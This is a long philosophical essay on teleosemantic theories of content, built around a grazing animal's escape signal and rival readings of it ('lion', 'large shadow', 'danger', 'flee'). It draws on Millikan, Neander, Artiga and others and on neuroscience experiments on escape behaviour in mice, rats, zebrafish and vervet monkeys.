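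The same holds for the grazing animal. The signal indicates lions only by indicating large shadows, so if selection favoured it for indicating lions, it also favoured it for indicating large shadows. Dretske's demand for certainty makes the difficulty worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection cannot favour a mechanism for doing something the mechanism has never done. If the ancestors lived as in the invented record, their signals never made a lion certain, so by his standard selection could not have favoured the signal for indicating lions.

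Dretske's own answer relied on an animal's ability to keep learning new cues. Loewer objected in 1987 that learning stops at death, when the list of cues is complete. Bacteria and innately timid grazing animals also don't learn such cues. To explain how their signals could represent something distant, other teleosemanticists looked at what happens after the signal.

### What made running useful

Ruth Millikan divides a representational system into a producer, which makes the signal, and a consumer, which acts on it. When a beaver slaps the water, it is the producer, and the other beavers that dive are the consumers. In the grazing animal, the visual system produces the signal, and the motor system that makes the animal run consumes it.

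On her theory, we find the signal's content by asking what past consumers of this type did that led selection to keep them. The grazing animal's ancestors escaped being eaten by running. For the occasions when running saved them, we then ask what the signal had to correspond to for running to have this effect in the usual way. A predator, or some other danger, had to be close. The signal therefore represents a predator or a danger, and it is false when a cloud triggers it.

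*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains how a defender of Millikan can answer the objection that the shadow was also needed. Without the shadow, the signal would not have occurred and the animal would have stayed where it was. But the defender can hold the signal fixed and ask which other facts explain the consumer's success. Once the signal has occurred and the animal is running, its safety depends heavily on whether a lion was there, but not on whether a shadow fell.

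When we held the shadow fixed in the stimulus experiment, the lion had no effect on the signal. If we instead hold the signal fixed, whether running helps depends on the lion and not the shadow. Tests that look only at causes favour the patch on the eye because it is next to the signal. The consumer gives us a reason to look further back in the chain, because the patch isn't what endangers the animal.

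Running also requires oxygen and gravity, but the signal presumably doesn't mean "predator, with enough oxygen to run". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters exclude such conditions because these hold whether or not the signal occurs. Another objection is that the content might become absurdly detailed. A frog gains nothing by catching an infected fly, or a healthy one next to a hungry crow, so its signal might mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if some pattern reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and none does.

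Millikan's reply makes the content depend partly on the producer, which could count against "lion" because no pattern on the grazing animal's eye distinguishes a lion from a cloud. But the patch does carry some information about lions, since it raises the probability that one is present from 0.06 to 0.19. Millikan can keep the lion and exclude the crow if she requires only that a pattern make its content more probable, though she then needs to say how much more probable.

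Papineau reaches a similar conclusion with a general formula. When a consumer responds to a signal with some behaviour, the signal represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour achieves its purpose. His example is alarm calls among vervet monkeys. The monkeys climb trees when they hear the call for leopards and look up when they hear the call for eagles. If they respond to a call in a way that suits an approaching eagle, the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes often prompt it.

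The end E can be something more immediate than survival. Papineau says that a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce within the larger system. For the heart, this is pumping rather than supplying oxygen, because the heart isn't malfunctioning when the lungs fail. Likewise, the grazing animal's running does its job if the animal escapes its attacker, even if it dies of an infection that evening.

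This also explains how a false signal can be lucky. Suppose the animal runs from a cloud and so avoids a tree that falls a moment later. If the signal means "predator", it was false but happened to save the animal's life. Papineau compares this to an insect whose camouflage delights a child, who laughs and scares away a bird. The camouflage saves the insect, but not by hiding it, which is its specific function. But if the grazing animal's signal means "danger", it was true.

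### How often a good signal can be wrong

A signal that means "lion" is false about 81% of the time in the invented record. Natural selection can still produce such a signal, because staying when there is a lion does much more harm than running when there isn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an animal that runs always gets away safely but loses 1 unit, whether or not a lion is there. An animal that stays loses nothing if there is no lion, but an average of 20 units if there is one.

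If p is the probability that a lion is close, the average loss from staying is 20p and the loss from running is 1. Running is therefore better whenever p is more than 0.05. After the signal, p is 0.19, so the average loss from staying is 3.8. When there has been no signal, p is 12.3/747.5, or 0.016, and the average loss from staying is about 0.3.

| Policy over 1,000 moments (invented numbers) | Times the animal runs | Lions it stays near | Total cost |
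|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | 0 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Always run | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Run when the signal occurs | 252.5 | 12.3 | 498.5 |
| Run from lions and nothing else | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Running on the signal is much better than ignoring it or running all the time, even though 204.8 of the 252.5 runs are unnecessary. Running would still be worthwhile if 94% of signals came without a lion.

An animal could not easily do better by being choosier. Suppose a mutant's detector ignored half of the 190 harmless shadows that now trigger the signal. The mutant would save 95 units. But it would lose 20 units instead of 1, an extra 19, for every lion it missed as a result, so it would be worse off if it missed more than five of the lions that now trigger the signal. Only a detector that could tell lions from clouds very well would be an improvement, and the animal may be unable to build one.

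Papineau uses similar reasoning against the objection that evolution selects for success and not for truth. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the great majority of the monkeys' "eagle" calls are false alarms. The troop only glances upwards after a false alarm, whereas a monkey may die if the troop misses an eagle. Only the true calls bring any benefit, so being false is not part of the call's function.

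This calculation removes an objection to the view that the escape signal means "lion", but it doesn't show that the view is correct. We should expect a well-designed signal for something rare and deadly to have a high rate of false alarms, so that rate is no evidence against "lion". Someone who thinks the signal means "large shadow" can still say that it is nearly always right, and that running from large shadows is a good policy because one in five comes with a lion.

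### What the detector was selected to respond to

Neander thinks consumer theories look in the wrong place for what a sensory signal represents. On her theory, a sensory system has the function of producing certain signals in response to certain things, and each signal represents what the system is supposed to respond to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a signal R represents C, and not something closer to the signal in the causal chain, if two conditions hold.

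- Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The lion fails the first condition. Lions do trigger the signal, but an elephant or a board of the same size would too. The detector never distinguished lions from other things of that size, so selection could not have favoured it for doing so. Large shadows meet this condition. The second condition rules out the dark patch on the eye, because the ancestors' detectors responded to patches as a means of responding to shadows. We could perhaps say that the signal represents the large thing that casts the shadow, but a cloud is a large thing too, so on either reading the signal is correct when a cloud triggers it.

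The second condition is a clever answer to the distality problem because it explains, without relying on learning, why the content is not at the eye. But the shadow was worth responding to because lions cast it, so one may ask why the chain of means and ends should stop before the lion. Neander needs the first condition to stop it there. Some critics doubt that the two conditions fit together. Schulte thinks they do, but argues that they give the wrong content in some cases, probably including smell.

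Neander's theory leaves less room for error, but still some. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its signal is then false even if it means only "small, dark, moving thing". The grazing animal's signal would still be false about 6% of the time.

The frog has been the standard test case for these theories. The table shows the content each theory assigns to the frog's signal and the content it would seem to assign to the grazing animal's.

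| Theory | Frog's signal | Escape signal | When a cloud triggers the escape signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | predator or danger | false |
| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | large shadow, or the large thing that casts it | true |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | predator that casts a large shadow | false |
| Martínez | fly | lion | false |

Nicholas Agar holds that the signal represents every property that helped to explain why selection kept it. Manolo Martínez holds that it represents the natural kind that explains why those properties so often occur together. Other philosophers think nothing settles what the signal represents. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in this, and Bergman compares the indeterminacy to the harmless vagueness of ordinary words.

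### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented an animal in 1992 to show what is odd about what consumer-based theories imply. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu like being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this habit keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf nearby, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

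Pietroski finds this hard to believe. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to join them. Similarly, we could imagine a grazing animal that has never seen a lion and would ignore one that cast no shadow, but runs from every cloud. It seems strange to insist that this animal is thinking about predators.

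Millikan accepts the result. She replies that a signal need not represent what causes it, or else no tortoise could represent something as food, because nutritional value can't affect its eyes. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that content should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Neander instead wants contents that are useful to scientists who study vision. They usually suppose that the brain represents a thing's visible surface before anything deeper, such as whether it is good to eat.

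In a more complicated animal, both sides could be right about different signals. Papineau describes a visual system in which one mechanism detects edges and a later one uses its output to build up representations of whole objects. The early signal represents edges because the next mechanism processes it in ways that suit edges. A brain might likewise have an early signal that represents large shadows and a later one that represents danger. The dispute remains for the simplest animals, in which a single signal connects the eye to the legs.

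### Selection of and selection for

Fodor once devised a teleological theory, but soon gave it up and became one of the approach's most determined critics. His main objection was that natural selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. Suppose the flies in the frog's pond were the only small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have helped the frog just as much as snapping at flies. We can describe the signal's function either way, but then its content depends on our choice of description rather than on facts about the frog.

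The usual reply distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, since two properties can always go together and still play different causal roles. Selection of hearts that pump was also selection of hearts that thump, because they were the same hearts. But there was selection only for pumping, because only pumping helped hearts to spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers have accepted this distinction.

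We can apply this to the grazing animal by imagining that the shadows had come without lions. On the invented figures, each run would have lost the animal 1 unit and gained it nothing. Animals that ignored shadows would have done better, so selection would not have kept the habit of running from them without the lions. The invented record already includes 190 runs from harmless shadows, which were a pure loss, and the habit persisted in spite of them.

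However, the shadows were essential too, because the ancestors' detectors would not have set the animals running when lions came if they had not responded to shadows. Selection favoured the detectors both for responding to shadows and for getting the animals away from lions, since responding to shadows was how they got the animals away. Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increases the uptake of oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so it is healthier and has more young. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, none of which is a mere accompaniment like the heart's noise.

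We can explain why the animal runs from shadows by asking what selection would have kept, but that doesn't settle whether the signal represents the shadow or the lion. For that, we still have to decide whether the signal's producer or its consumer determines what it represents.

It is also hard to decide between "lion", "predator" and "danger" by asking what the signal is for. If the lions had eaten only plants, selection would not have kept the habit of running, so it mattered that they were dangerous. But selection would have kept the habit if leopards that hunted in the same way had replaced every lion, so it did not matter that they were lions. It would also have kept the habit if the shadows had come from falling trees that the animal could outrun. Continuing in this way leads to "something that running protects against". A signal with that content would be correct exactly when running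 is worthwhile, which hardly describes the world around the animal. A defender of "lion" can reply that a function depends on what actually happened, and that lions, not trees, killed the animals that stayed.

In later work Fodor turned to properties that are more closely tied together. He assumed, for instance, that by a law of nature every creature with a heart has a kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that two properties with different effects can play different parts in the history of selection, and that two with exactly the same effects are arguably a single property. This is a good reply for hearts and kidneys, but it is less helpful for being a lion and being dangerous. Although these are different properties, lions are dangerous because of what they are, so both properties belong to the same explanation of why running helped.

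### Choosing the property that explains the others

Marc Artiga's solution in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* relies on relations of this kind. He separates horizontal indeterminacy, about which event in the causal chain a signal represents (the distality problem), from vertical indeterminacy, about which property of that event it represents. He thinks Millikan's appeal to the consumer deals only with horizontal indeterminacy, because many properties of a predator help explain why running from it was useful.

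His main example is a dragonfly. Certain neurons fire only when a small target moves in the right direction across the right part of the insect's view. Their firing makes the dragonfly chase the target, and it catches its prey in up to 95% of cases. If we assume for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes, the neurons might represent a mosquito, something nutritious, something small or something that isn't poisonous, since each of these explains why the chase was worthwhile.

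Artiga starts with the properties that the consumer theory leaves as candidates for the signal's content. The content is whichever property, or group of properties, best explains why the rest tend to occur together. One way to compare the candidates is to count how many of the other properties each one explains. He illustrates this with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that inflames the lungs and can make men infertile. The disease partly explains both the inflammation and the infertility, but neither explains the disease.

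Suppose that lions are the grazing animal's only danger and that the remaining properties are being a lion, being a predator, being fast and being dangerous. Being a lion helps to explain the other three. Being a predator and being fast each help to explain only being dangerous, which explains none of the others. The signal therefore means "lion", because being a lion helps to explain the most other properties. If leopards and hyenas had also eaten many of the animal's ancestors, running would often have helped when no lion was present, and "predator" would seem a better answer.

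Artiga takes the idea of looking at how the properties are related from Martínez, but he thinks Martínez's theory has two defects. Because it doesn't appeal to a consumer, it includes patterns of light on the eye among the properties to be unified. It also requires everything that can be represented to be a natural cluster of properties, which redness may not be. Artiga's own theory avoids both defects. He also explains why we shouldn't accept every candidate at once, as Agar's theory tends to do. A theory has to do more than give definite contents, since a theory on which all mental states mean "today is Tuesday" would do that too.

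Artiga's proposal is the best answer so far to the question of lion, predator or danger, but it has weaknesses. The count depends on how finely we divide up the properties, so we need a principled list before we start counting. It is also not obvious why the way a lion's properties explain one another should determine what an animal represents when that animal can't tell a lion from a cloud. Artiga replies in effect that teleosemantics already relies on explanation, because a function is an effect that explains why a trait exists. And since he builds on the consumer theory, his argument gives Neander no reason to give up "large shadow".

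### Useful signals that are always false

Mendelovici (2012) argued that teleosemantics cannot properly allow for reliable misrepresentation, which she describes loosely as getting things wrong in the same way all the time. If nothing is really coloured, for example, our experiences of colour are always false but still useful. Someone who always misrepresents their car as red can find it in a car park by looking for something red.

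Such an experience occurs whenever an object's surface reflects light in a certain way. Our ancestors presumably had the same experience in the same conditions, and it was useful to them because it tracked this property of surfaces. So teleosemantics implies that the experience represents the surface property, which objects really have, and is true after all.

The theory can allow for errors of this kind for a while after the environment changes. If ancestral objects had been coloured and later lost their colours, our experiences would still represent colours and would now be false. But the experiences would also help us track surfaces, so selection would eventually give them a new content that made them true. Mendelovici thinks that errors that are both lasting and useful should also be possible, and that a theory of representation should not rule them out in advance.

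The grazing animal's signal is not a case of reliable misrepresentation, although it is useful and, if it means "lion", usually false. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici 2016) tightens Mendelovici's definition so that every use of the signal to attribute the property must be false, partly because danger signals may be false alarms most of the time without being reliable misrepresentations. The escape signal is true on 47.7 of the 252.5 occasions on which it occurs, and on the consumer theory those occasions explain its content.

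Artiga had suggested the tighter definition as a correction in a 2013 paper defending teleosemantics. He agrees with her that teleosemantics cannot allow for the lasting and useful cases, which she calls clean, but he denies that this counts against the theory.

A clear case would need a grazing animal whose signal means "lion" although no lion has ever come near it or its ancestors. If running from large shadows had always saved these animals from rockfalls instead, teleosemantics would imply that their signal means "falling rock" or "danger". This seems right, because it's hard to see what could make it mean "lion". People can appeal to how red things look to them as independent evidence of what their colour experiences represent. We have no such evidence about the grazing animal, so Mendelovici's argument is much weaker for simple signals than for human experience.

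### An animal without a past

If a signal's content depends on its history, the signals in an exact copy of an animal could lack content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form a perfect physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks and talks like him, and Davidson's friends notice nothing. But selection played no part in producing Swampman, so the standard version of teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. By the same reasoning, a swamp copy of the grazing animal would run when a lion's shadow fell on it, but its signal would be neither true nor false.

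Many people find this incredible, at least about Swampman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that things with such intricate parts have always been products of selection or design, so we assume out of habit that Swampman's parts have functions too. Another compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could easily imagine water without H₂O, but if water is H₂O, there could be no such thing. Similarly, we may be able to imagine a Swampman with thoughts even though there could not be one. Papineau has defended a third reply, that teleosemantics only claims to explain what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

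Some critics answer this last reply with real cases, such as the first animal in which a mutation connected a dark patch on the eye to running. It ran from lions just as its descendants did, but selection had not yet favoured the connection. Teleosemantics implies that the signal had content in the descendants but not in the first animal. This is less shocking than the result for Swampman, because a teleosemanticist can say that the first signal had no function either, and that it gained both function and content as selection began to act on it. But the case shows that the theory sometimes treats two real animals differently even though they respond to lions in exactly the same way.

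Relying on history also makes it hard in practice to find out what the signal represents, because that depends on what killed the animals that did not run, and there is usually no record of this. For such reasons, some philosophers have tried to explain representation using functions that do not depend on history. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) examines the two most developed attempts.

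Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation, such as a body's correction of its own temperature. On his theory, a signal represents a lion only if the system that produces it tends to change the signal when no lion is there. The grazing animal's visual system doesn't tend to do this when a cloud passes, though it does turn the signal off when the dark patch goes away. So his theory seems to favour the patch or the shadow. Bence Nanay says that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the animal's fitness if the trait did it. He also says that a signal that guides action represents what it has the function of carrying information about. Better information about lions would help the grazing animal, since on the invented costs a perfect lion detector would reduce the total from 498.5 to 60. So Nanay's theory supports "lion", or perhaps "predator" or "danger".

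Both theories depend on what the animal's systems are disposed to do, and Hundertmark argues that this leads to a dilemma. If these dispositions depend on the animal's actual body and surroundings, signals lose their content too easily. A blindfold or a dark night prevents the visual system from correcting itself, so on Schroeder's theory its signals would stop representing anything. On Nanay's theory, the signals of a grazing animal in a pen too small to run in would also lose their content, because information about lions could no longer help it.

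The other option is to consider only what the systems would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, without the film. But then we have to explain why daylight and open ground are standard for the grazing animal, and darkness and pens are not. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that the animal's visual system and its running evolved in daylight and on open ground, and this makes content depend on history again.

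## Triggering the signal and seeing what it does

Experimenters can test what the grazing animal's signal does now, even though they can't observe what killed its ancestors. They could use an electrode to trigger the signal when there is no lion or shadow, and a drug to silence it when a lion's shadow appears. If the animal runs in the first case and stays in the second, the signal makes it run. These experiments change the signal itself, whereas the board and the goggles changed only what reached the animal's eye.

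### Information that the animal doesn't use

A brain state can carry information that doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose some cells in the grazing animal's hearing system respond to rustling grass, which lions cause far more often than clouds do. An experimenter could often tell lions from clouds by recording these cells. But if the animal runs from every large shadow, whether or not the grass rustles, this information doesn't affect whether it runs.

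Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe several ways the brain can contain information without using it. The information may be in a format that later cells can't use. The eye's output, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it further before the object's identity is easy to read off. Researchers often count information as usable if they can recover it with a linear decoder, which multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The information may also be in a part of the brain that has no connection to the part that needs it, or it may be easy to read and in the right place but still have no effect.

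The information a researcher can decode is therefore a poor guide to the information the animal uses. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), cited in Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), found that only some of the information they could decode from brain activity was statistically related to behaviour.

Triggering a signal tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and silencing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Neither result is decisive alone. An animal that still runs after an experimenter silences the signal may have a second pathway from its eyes to its legs. An artificial burst of activity might make the animal run by activating connections that the signal doesn't normally affect.

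### Switching an escape on and off

In mice, the decision to run from an immediate threat depends on excitatory cells in the dorsal periaqueductal gray (dPAG), a region of the midbrain. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) examines the surrounding inhibitory cells, which reduce the excitatory cells' activity. The researchers used optogenetics, genetically altering the inhibitory cells so that light would activate them in some mice and silence them in others. They then presented threats in an arena with a shelter and measured how often the mice escaped.

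*Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* reports the same kind of experiment on the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a largely inhibitory area that receives input from the eye. The table gives averages for the dPAG and medians for the vLGN.

| Intervention as the threat appeared | Threat | Probability of escape without the light | Probability of escape with the light |
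|---|---|---|---|
| Activating inhibitory dPAG cells | normal | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Silencing inhibitory dPAG cells | faint | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Activating inhibitory vLGN cells | high-contrast looming shape | 1.00 | 0 |
| Silencing inhibitory vLGN cells | low-contrast looming shape | 0.23 | 0.52 |

Stempel and colleagues checked that the light had not simply stopped the mice from moving. It didn't change their average speed while they explored, and it had no effect on escape if it ended just as the threat appeared. When the experimenters activated the inhibitory cells after an escape had begun, the mice often stopped short of the shelter. When the experimenters silenced the cells at that stage, the mice tended to overshoot the shelter, and the average distance they ran rose from 50 to 69 centimetres.

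These cells clearly affect whether and how far a mouse runs, but that effect doesn't show what they represent. The dPAG receives signals about threats from many parts of the brain, and its inhibitory cells hold back escape whatever the threat is. Stempel and colleagues carefully describe the cells as setting a threshold for escape. That threshold can rise, so that the mouse needs stronger evidence before it runs, without any change in the evidence it has or what that evidence is about.

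Experimenters have also made animals flee when no threat was present. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* describes rats that left a nest to collect food pellets. When the experimenters used light to activate dPAG cells in nine of the rats, they fled back to the nest without the pellet, whether it was 25 or 76 centimetres from the nest. Four control rats, whose cells did not respond to the light, showed no sign of fear.

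No predator was present, so if the activity in the dPAG meant "danger", it was false. But if it meant "flee", it was an instruction that the rats carried out, and nothing was false. The rats ran to the nest, so the activity did more than make their legs move. The experiment is good evidence that the activity can cause flight, but it doesn't show whether the rats misrepresented anything.

Silencing can also show what has changed in an animal that no longer runs. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) taught mice to ignore a looming disc. They put a barrier in front of the shelter and showed the mice discs of increasing contrast. Once they took the barrier away, the mice rarely ran from the disc. When they silenced certain higher visual areas of the cortex during training, the mice failed to learn. Silencing the same areas had no effect on untrained mice, which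 kept escaping, or on trained mice, which kept ignoring the disc.

The trained mice depended on the vLGN instead. When the experimenters silenced it, the mice ran from the disc again, and when the silencing ended, they immediately went back to ignoring the disc. So learning had added a brake without destroying the route from the disc to escape. This matters for Buckner's theory, which requires an animal's mistakes to change the signal itself, because learning may have changed only what happens after the signal. But the vLGN can also inhibit the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps generate these escapes, so the brake may weaken the signal at an earlier stage. Recordings from the superior colliculus of trained mice could help decide between these explanations.

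### Removing the caller

When one animal warns another with a call, an experimenter can play the call through a loudspeaker. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler did this in a 1980 study of vervet monkeys, the animals in Papineau's example. They played recordings of the alarm calls when no predator was there. The monkeys still ran into trees after leopard calls, looked up after eagle calls, and looked down after snake calls.

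In nature, a monkey that hears a call may also see the predator, or see the caller run. The monkeys that heard recordings saw neither, so they must have been responding to the call.

The monkeys look up after one call and down after another, which counts against the view that all three calls simply mean "danger". However, a call that means "eagle" and a call that means "look up" would produce the same response. An experimenter could try to distinguish a report from an instruction by playing one call to monkeys in different situations. If the leopard call means "climb a tree", a monkey already at the top of a tree has nothing to do. If it means "leopard", the monkey might move to thinner branches or search the ground below. The more the right response varies with the situation, the harder it is to describe the call as a single instruction.

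In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a test for whether a signal is a report or an instruction. In his models, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. Both do well if the action suits the state. Lewis suggested that the signal is a report if the receiver has discretion over how to respond, and an instruction if the sender has the discretion. If neither has any, the signal corresponds equally well to the state and to the action. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations are meant to describe this situation. A signal that always makes an animal run seems to be of this kind, because nothing between the animal's eyes and its legs selects among different responses.

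A signal can work without its usual sender. Female *Photuris versicolor* fireflies answer the flashes of male *Photinus macdermotti* as females of the males' own species would, and eat the males that approach. In *Signaling without Cooperation*, Artiga explains that on the standard teleosemantic theory, the usual flash means roughly "female willing to mate", because approaching helped males in the past only when there was such a female. Sterelny and Stegmann object that this theory requires the sender and the receiver to benefit from each other, and a firefly gains nothing from its predator. Artiga defends the theory. Even if he is right, the flash could instead mean the instruction "approach". That would explain the male's behavior just as well, and the predator's flash would then not be false.

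### Two animals that run

A signal's further effects can make some accounts of what it represents more plausible than others. Consider two hypothetical grazing animals, the bolter and the searcher, whose signals respond to exactly the same dark patches. An experimenter triggers each animal's signal and watches what happens.

| What happens next (invented) | Bolter | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| At first | it runs | it runs |
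| Where it looks | straight ahead | into the long grass where lions hide |
| Where it goes | away, in any direction | up a kind of tree that lions avoid, though leopards climb it |
| If a buffalo appears nearby | it keeps running | it stops and goes back to grazing |

"Lion", "danger" and "flee" all fit the bolter's behavior equally well. So does "large shadow", if we also assume that the animal runs from large shadows. The signal only makes the animal run, and the way it runs is no better suited to escaping a lion than to escaping another threat.

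The searcher's response to a buffalo is the best evidence of what its signal means. A buffalo casts a large shadow, so if the signal means "large shadow", seeing the buffalo confirms it and gives the animal no reason to stop. If the signal means "lion", the buffalo explains the shadow another way, and the animal has much less reason to think a lion is near. In the invented record, we can assume that the lion cast the shadow in all 50 moments with both a lion and a large shadow. A lion is then close in only 10 of the 950 moments in which no lion casts a shadow. That is about 1%, well below the 5% at which running becomes worthwhile in the invented example.

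The tree the animal climbs helps to rule out "predator" as the signal's meaning, because it would be a poor refuge from a leopard. "Danger" fits even less well, since climbing a tree is a poor way to escape a rockfall. "Flee" doesn't explain why the animal searches the grass. We could expand it into "flee, search the grass, climb that kind of tree, and stop if you see a buffalo", but this only lists what the animal does, while "lion" explains why these responses go together.

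A defender of "large shadow" can reply that the signal might mean only that and set off a separate expectation of a lion, which then guides the search and the climb. To test this, the experimenter could silence the signal once the run has begun. If the searcher keeps looking for a lion and still stops when it sees the buffalo, something other than the signal is guiding it. If the search ends at once, the signal probably does more than start it. We would also want to know whether seeing the buffalo turns off the signal or only stops the run, as the vLGN might in trained mice.

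One animal could have both kinds of signal. Marquart, Tabor and colleagues (2019) found in *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* that less sudden threats make these fish escape after a delay and along flexible paths. A cluster of 38 cells, completely separate from the pathway for fast escapes, drives these delayed ones. Anyone making a claim about what a zebrafish's "escape signal" represents therefore has to specify which signal they mean.

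The bolter may also be simpler than most real animals. The review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* argues that even very fast escapes can take account of the animal's surroundings and of what it would lose by running. But this flexibility is evidence for "lion" only when the resulting behaviour suits lions better than the alternatives. Running to the nearest shelter doesn't meet that test, because it is sensible whether the threat is a lion, a hawk or hail.

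### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers speak of representation. They think different research requires different notions of representation, so a higher level isn't always better.

| Level | What makes an internal state a representation | Do the rustling cells qualify? | Does the escape signal qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it carries information about something | yes | yes |
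| 2 | its information is relevant to the animal's goals, or in a format the animal could use | yes, if later cells could read them | yes |
| 3 | it affects behaviour or other parts of the system | not for running | yes |

Level 1 leaves no room for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person in prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches to the left for an object on the right, although the glasses have removed no information. If a state only has to carry information about the object's position to represent it, this person represents the position as well as anyone else does.

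At Level 2, misrepresentation becomes possible once we say what task the state is supposed to help with. People sometimes see faces in electric sockets. If a brain area responded the same way to faces and sockets, at Level 1 we would say that it represents "face or socket". But if its task is to help us recognise people, its response to a socket is an error. Likewise, a cloud triggers a false signal in the grazing animal if the signal's task is to detect lions, but not if its task is to detect large shadows. Baker and colleagues accept that Level 2 provides no way to settle such disagreements about tasks.

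Level 3 starts from an actual mistake and looks for the state that caused it. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, we look for a state that made it act as if something were there. But the system may also have misused an accurate state. The person in prism glasses may have all the information needed to find the object and still reach the wrong way. When the grazing animal runs from a cloud, we could say that a false "lion" signal made it run, or that a correct "large shadow" signal made it run unnecessarily. Silencing the signal would stop the animal in either case.

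We can't tell which signals are false just from experiments on how the brain uses them. We also need a view about what each signal is for. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers know activity in the frog's brain helps it catch prey but still disagree about what that activity represents.

### When several contents remain

Suppose an experimenter has run every test on the bolter, and "large shadow", "lion", "danger" and "flee" all still fit. Exactly one of them could still be right, even though we haven't found out which. Experimenters often stimulate or silence a whole brain region when they would need to change only a few cells, so more precise experiments might reveal that the bolter is really a searcher. But if the bolter is as simple as it seems, those experiments would reveal nothing more. Even a complete history of its ancestors would leave Millikan and Neander disagreeing about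 whether the signal's consumer or its producer determines the content. Someone who believes in a single right answer therefore needs an argument that Millikan or Neander is wrong.

Another response is that the content of such a simple signal is indeterminate. Brian Skyrms, who developed Lewis's models, measures a signal's information about X as

log₂[P(X given the signal) / P(X)].

For the bolter, this gives 1.65 bits about a lion, 1.91 about a large shadow, 1.99 about a dark patch and 1.99 about running. Skyrms treats a whole list of such figures as the signal's informational content, rather than choosing one. A signal triggered by a cloud misinforms the animal about lions, because it raises the probability of a lion when there is none, but it doesn't misinform the animal about shadows.

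Daniel Dennett defends indeterminacy with the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where people use it with a local coin that puts the machine in the same state as a quarter does. The first time this happens, the state could be a mistake, or it could now stand for the local coin. Dennett thinks that once we know how the machine works and what people have used it for, there is no deeper fact about which it is. He says the same about animals, with natural selection in place of the machine's owners.

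This view seems reasonable for the bolter, because when a cloud triggers the signal, nothing the animal does depends on whether the signal wrongly represents a lion or correctly represents a large shadow. The view is less attractive for the searcher, because it treats "lion" and "large shadow" alike even though "lion" explains much more of what the animal does.

In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, Hacohen and Vishne argue that one brain state can have several definite contents at once. They discuss a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which two macaques watched moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether the monkeys should report the dots' main direction or their main colour. Most of the recorded cells responded to a mixture of things, but the group as a whole carried separate information about movement and colour.

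A simplified example shows how this is possible. Let X be the movement and Y the colour, and suppose two cells have activity n₁ = X/2 + Y/2 and n₂ = X/2 − Y/2. Neither cell's activity alone determines X or Y, but together they determine both, because n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y.

Hacohen and Vishne also hold that a brain state that represents X represents only X, much as being legally married to one person excludes being married to anyone else. But a person can have one legal spouse under one country's law and a different one under another's. Hacohen and Vishne argue that a brain state can likewise represent movement relative to one function and colour relative to another. Nature may provide both functions, but only a researcher can consider one and ignore the other, so what the state represents depends partly on the researcher's interests.

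This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Leeds is north of London and south of Edinburgh, and both facts hold without anyone choosing a reference city. A state's contents could likewise be relative to its functions and still be objective. We could also count the sum and the difference of the two cells' activity as two signals with one content each. The example also differs from the grazing animal's signal, which either occurs or doesn't. Hacohen and Vishne are willing to accept that the frog's signal has a disjunctive content.

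On their view, an ecologist could still say that the grazing animal's signal means "lion" and a vision scientist could say that it means "large shadow", and neither would be wrong. But then whether the signal is false would depend partly on who is studying it, and we wanted to explain how the animal could be wrong even when nobody is studying it.

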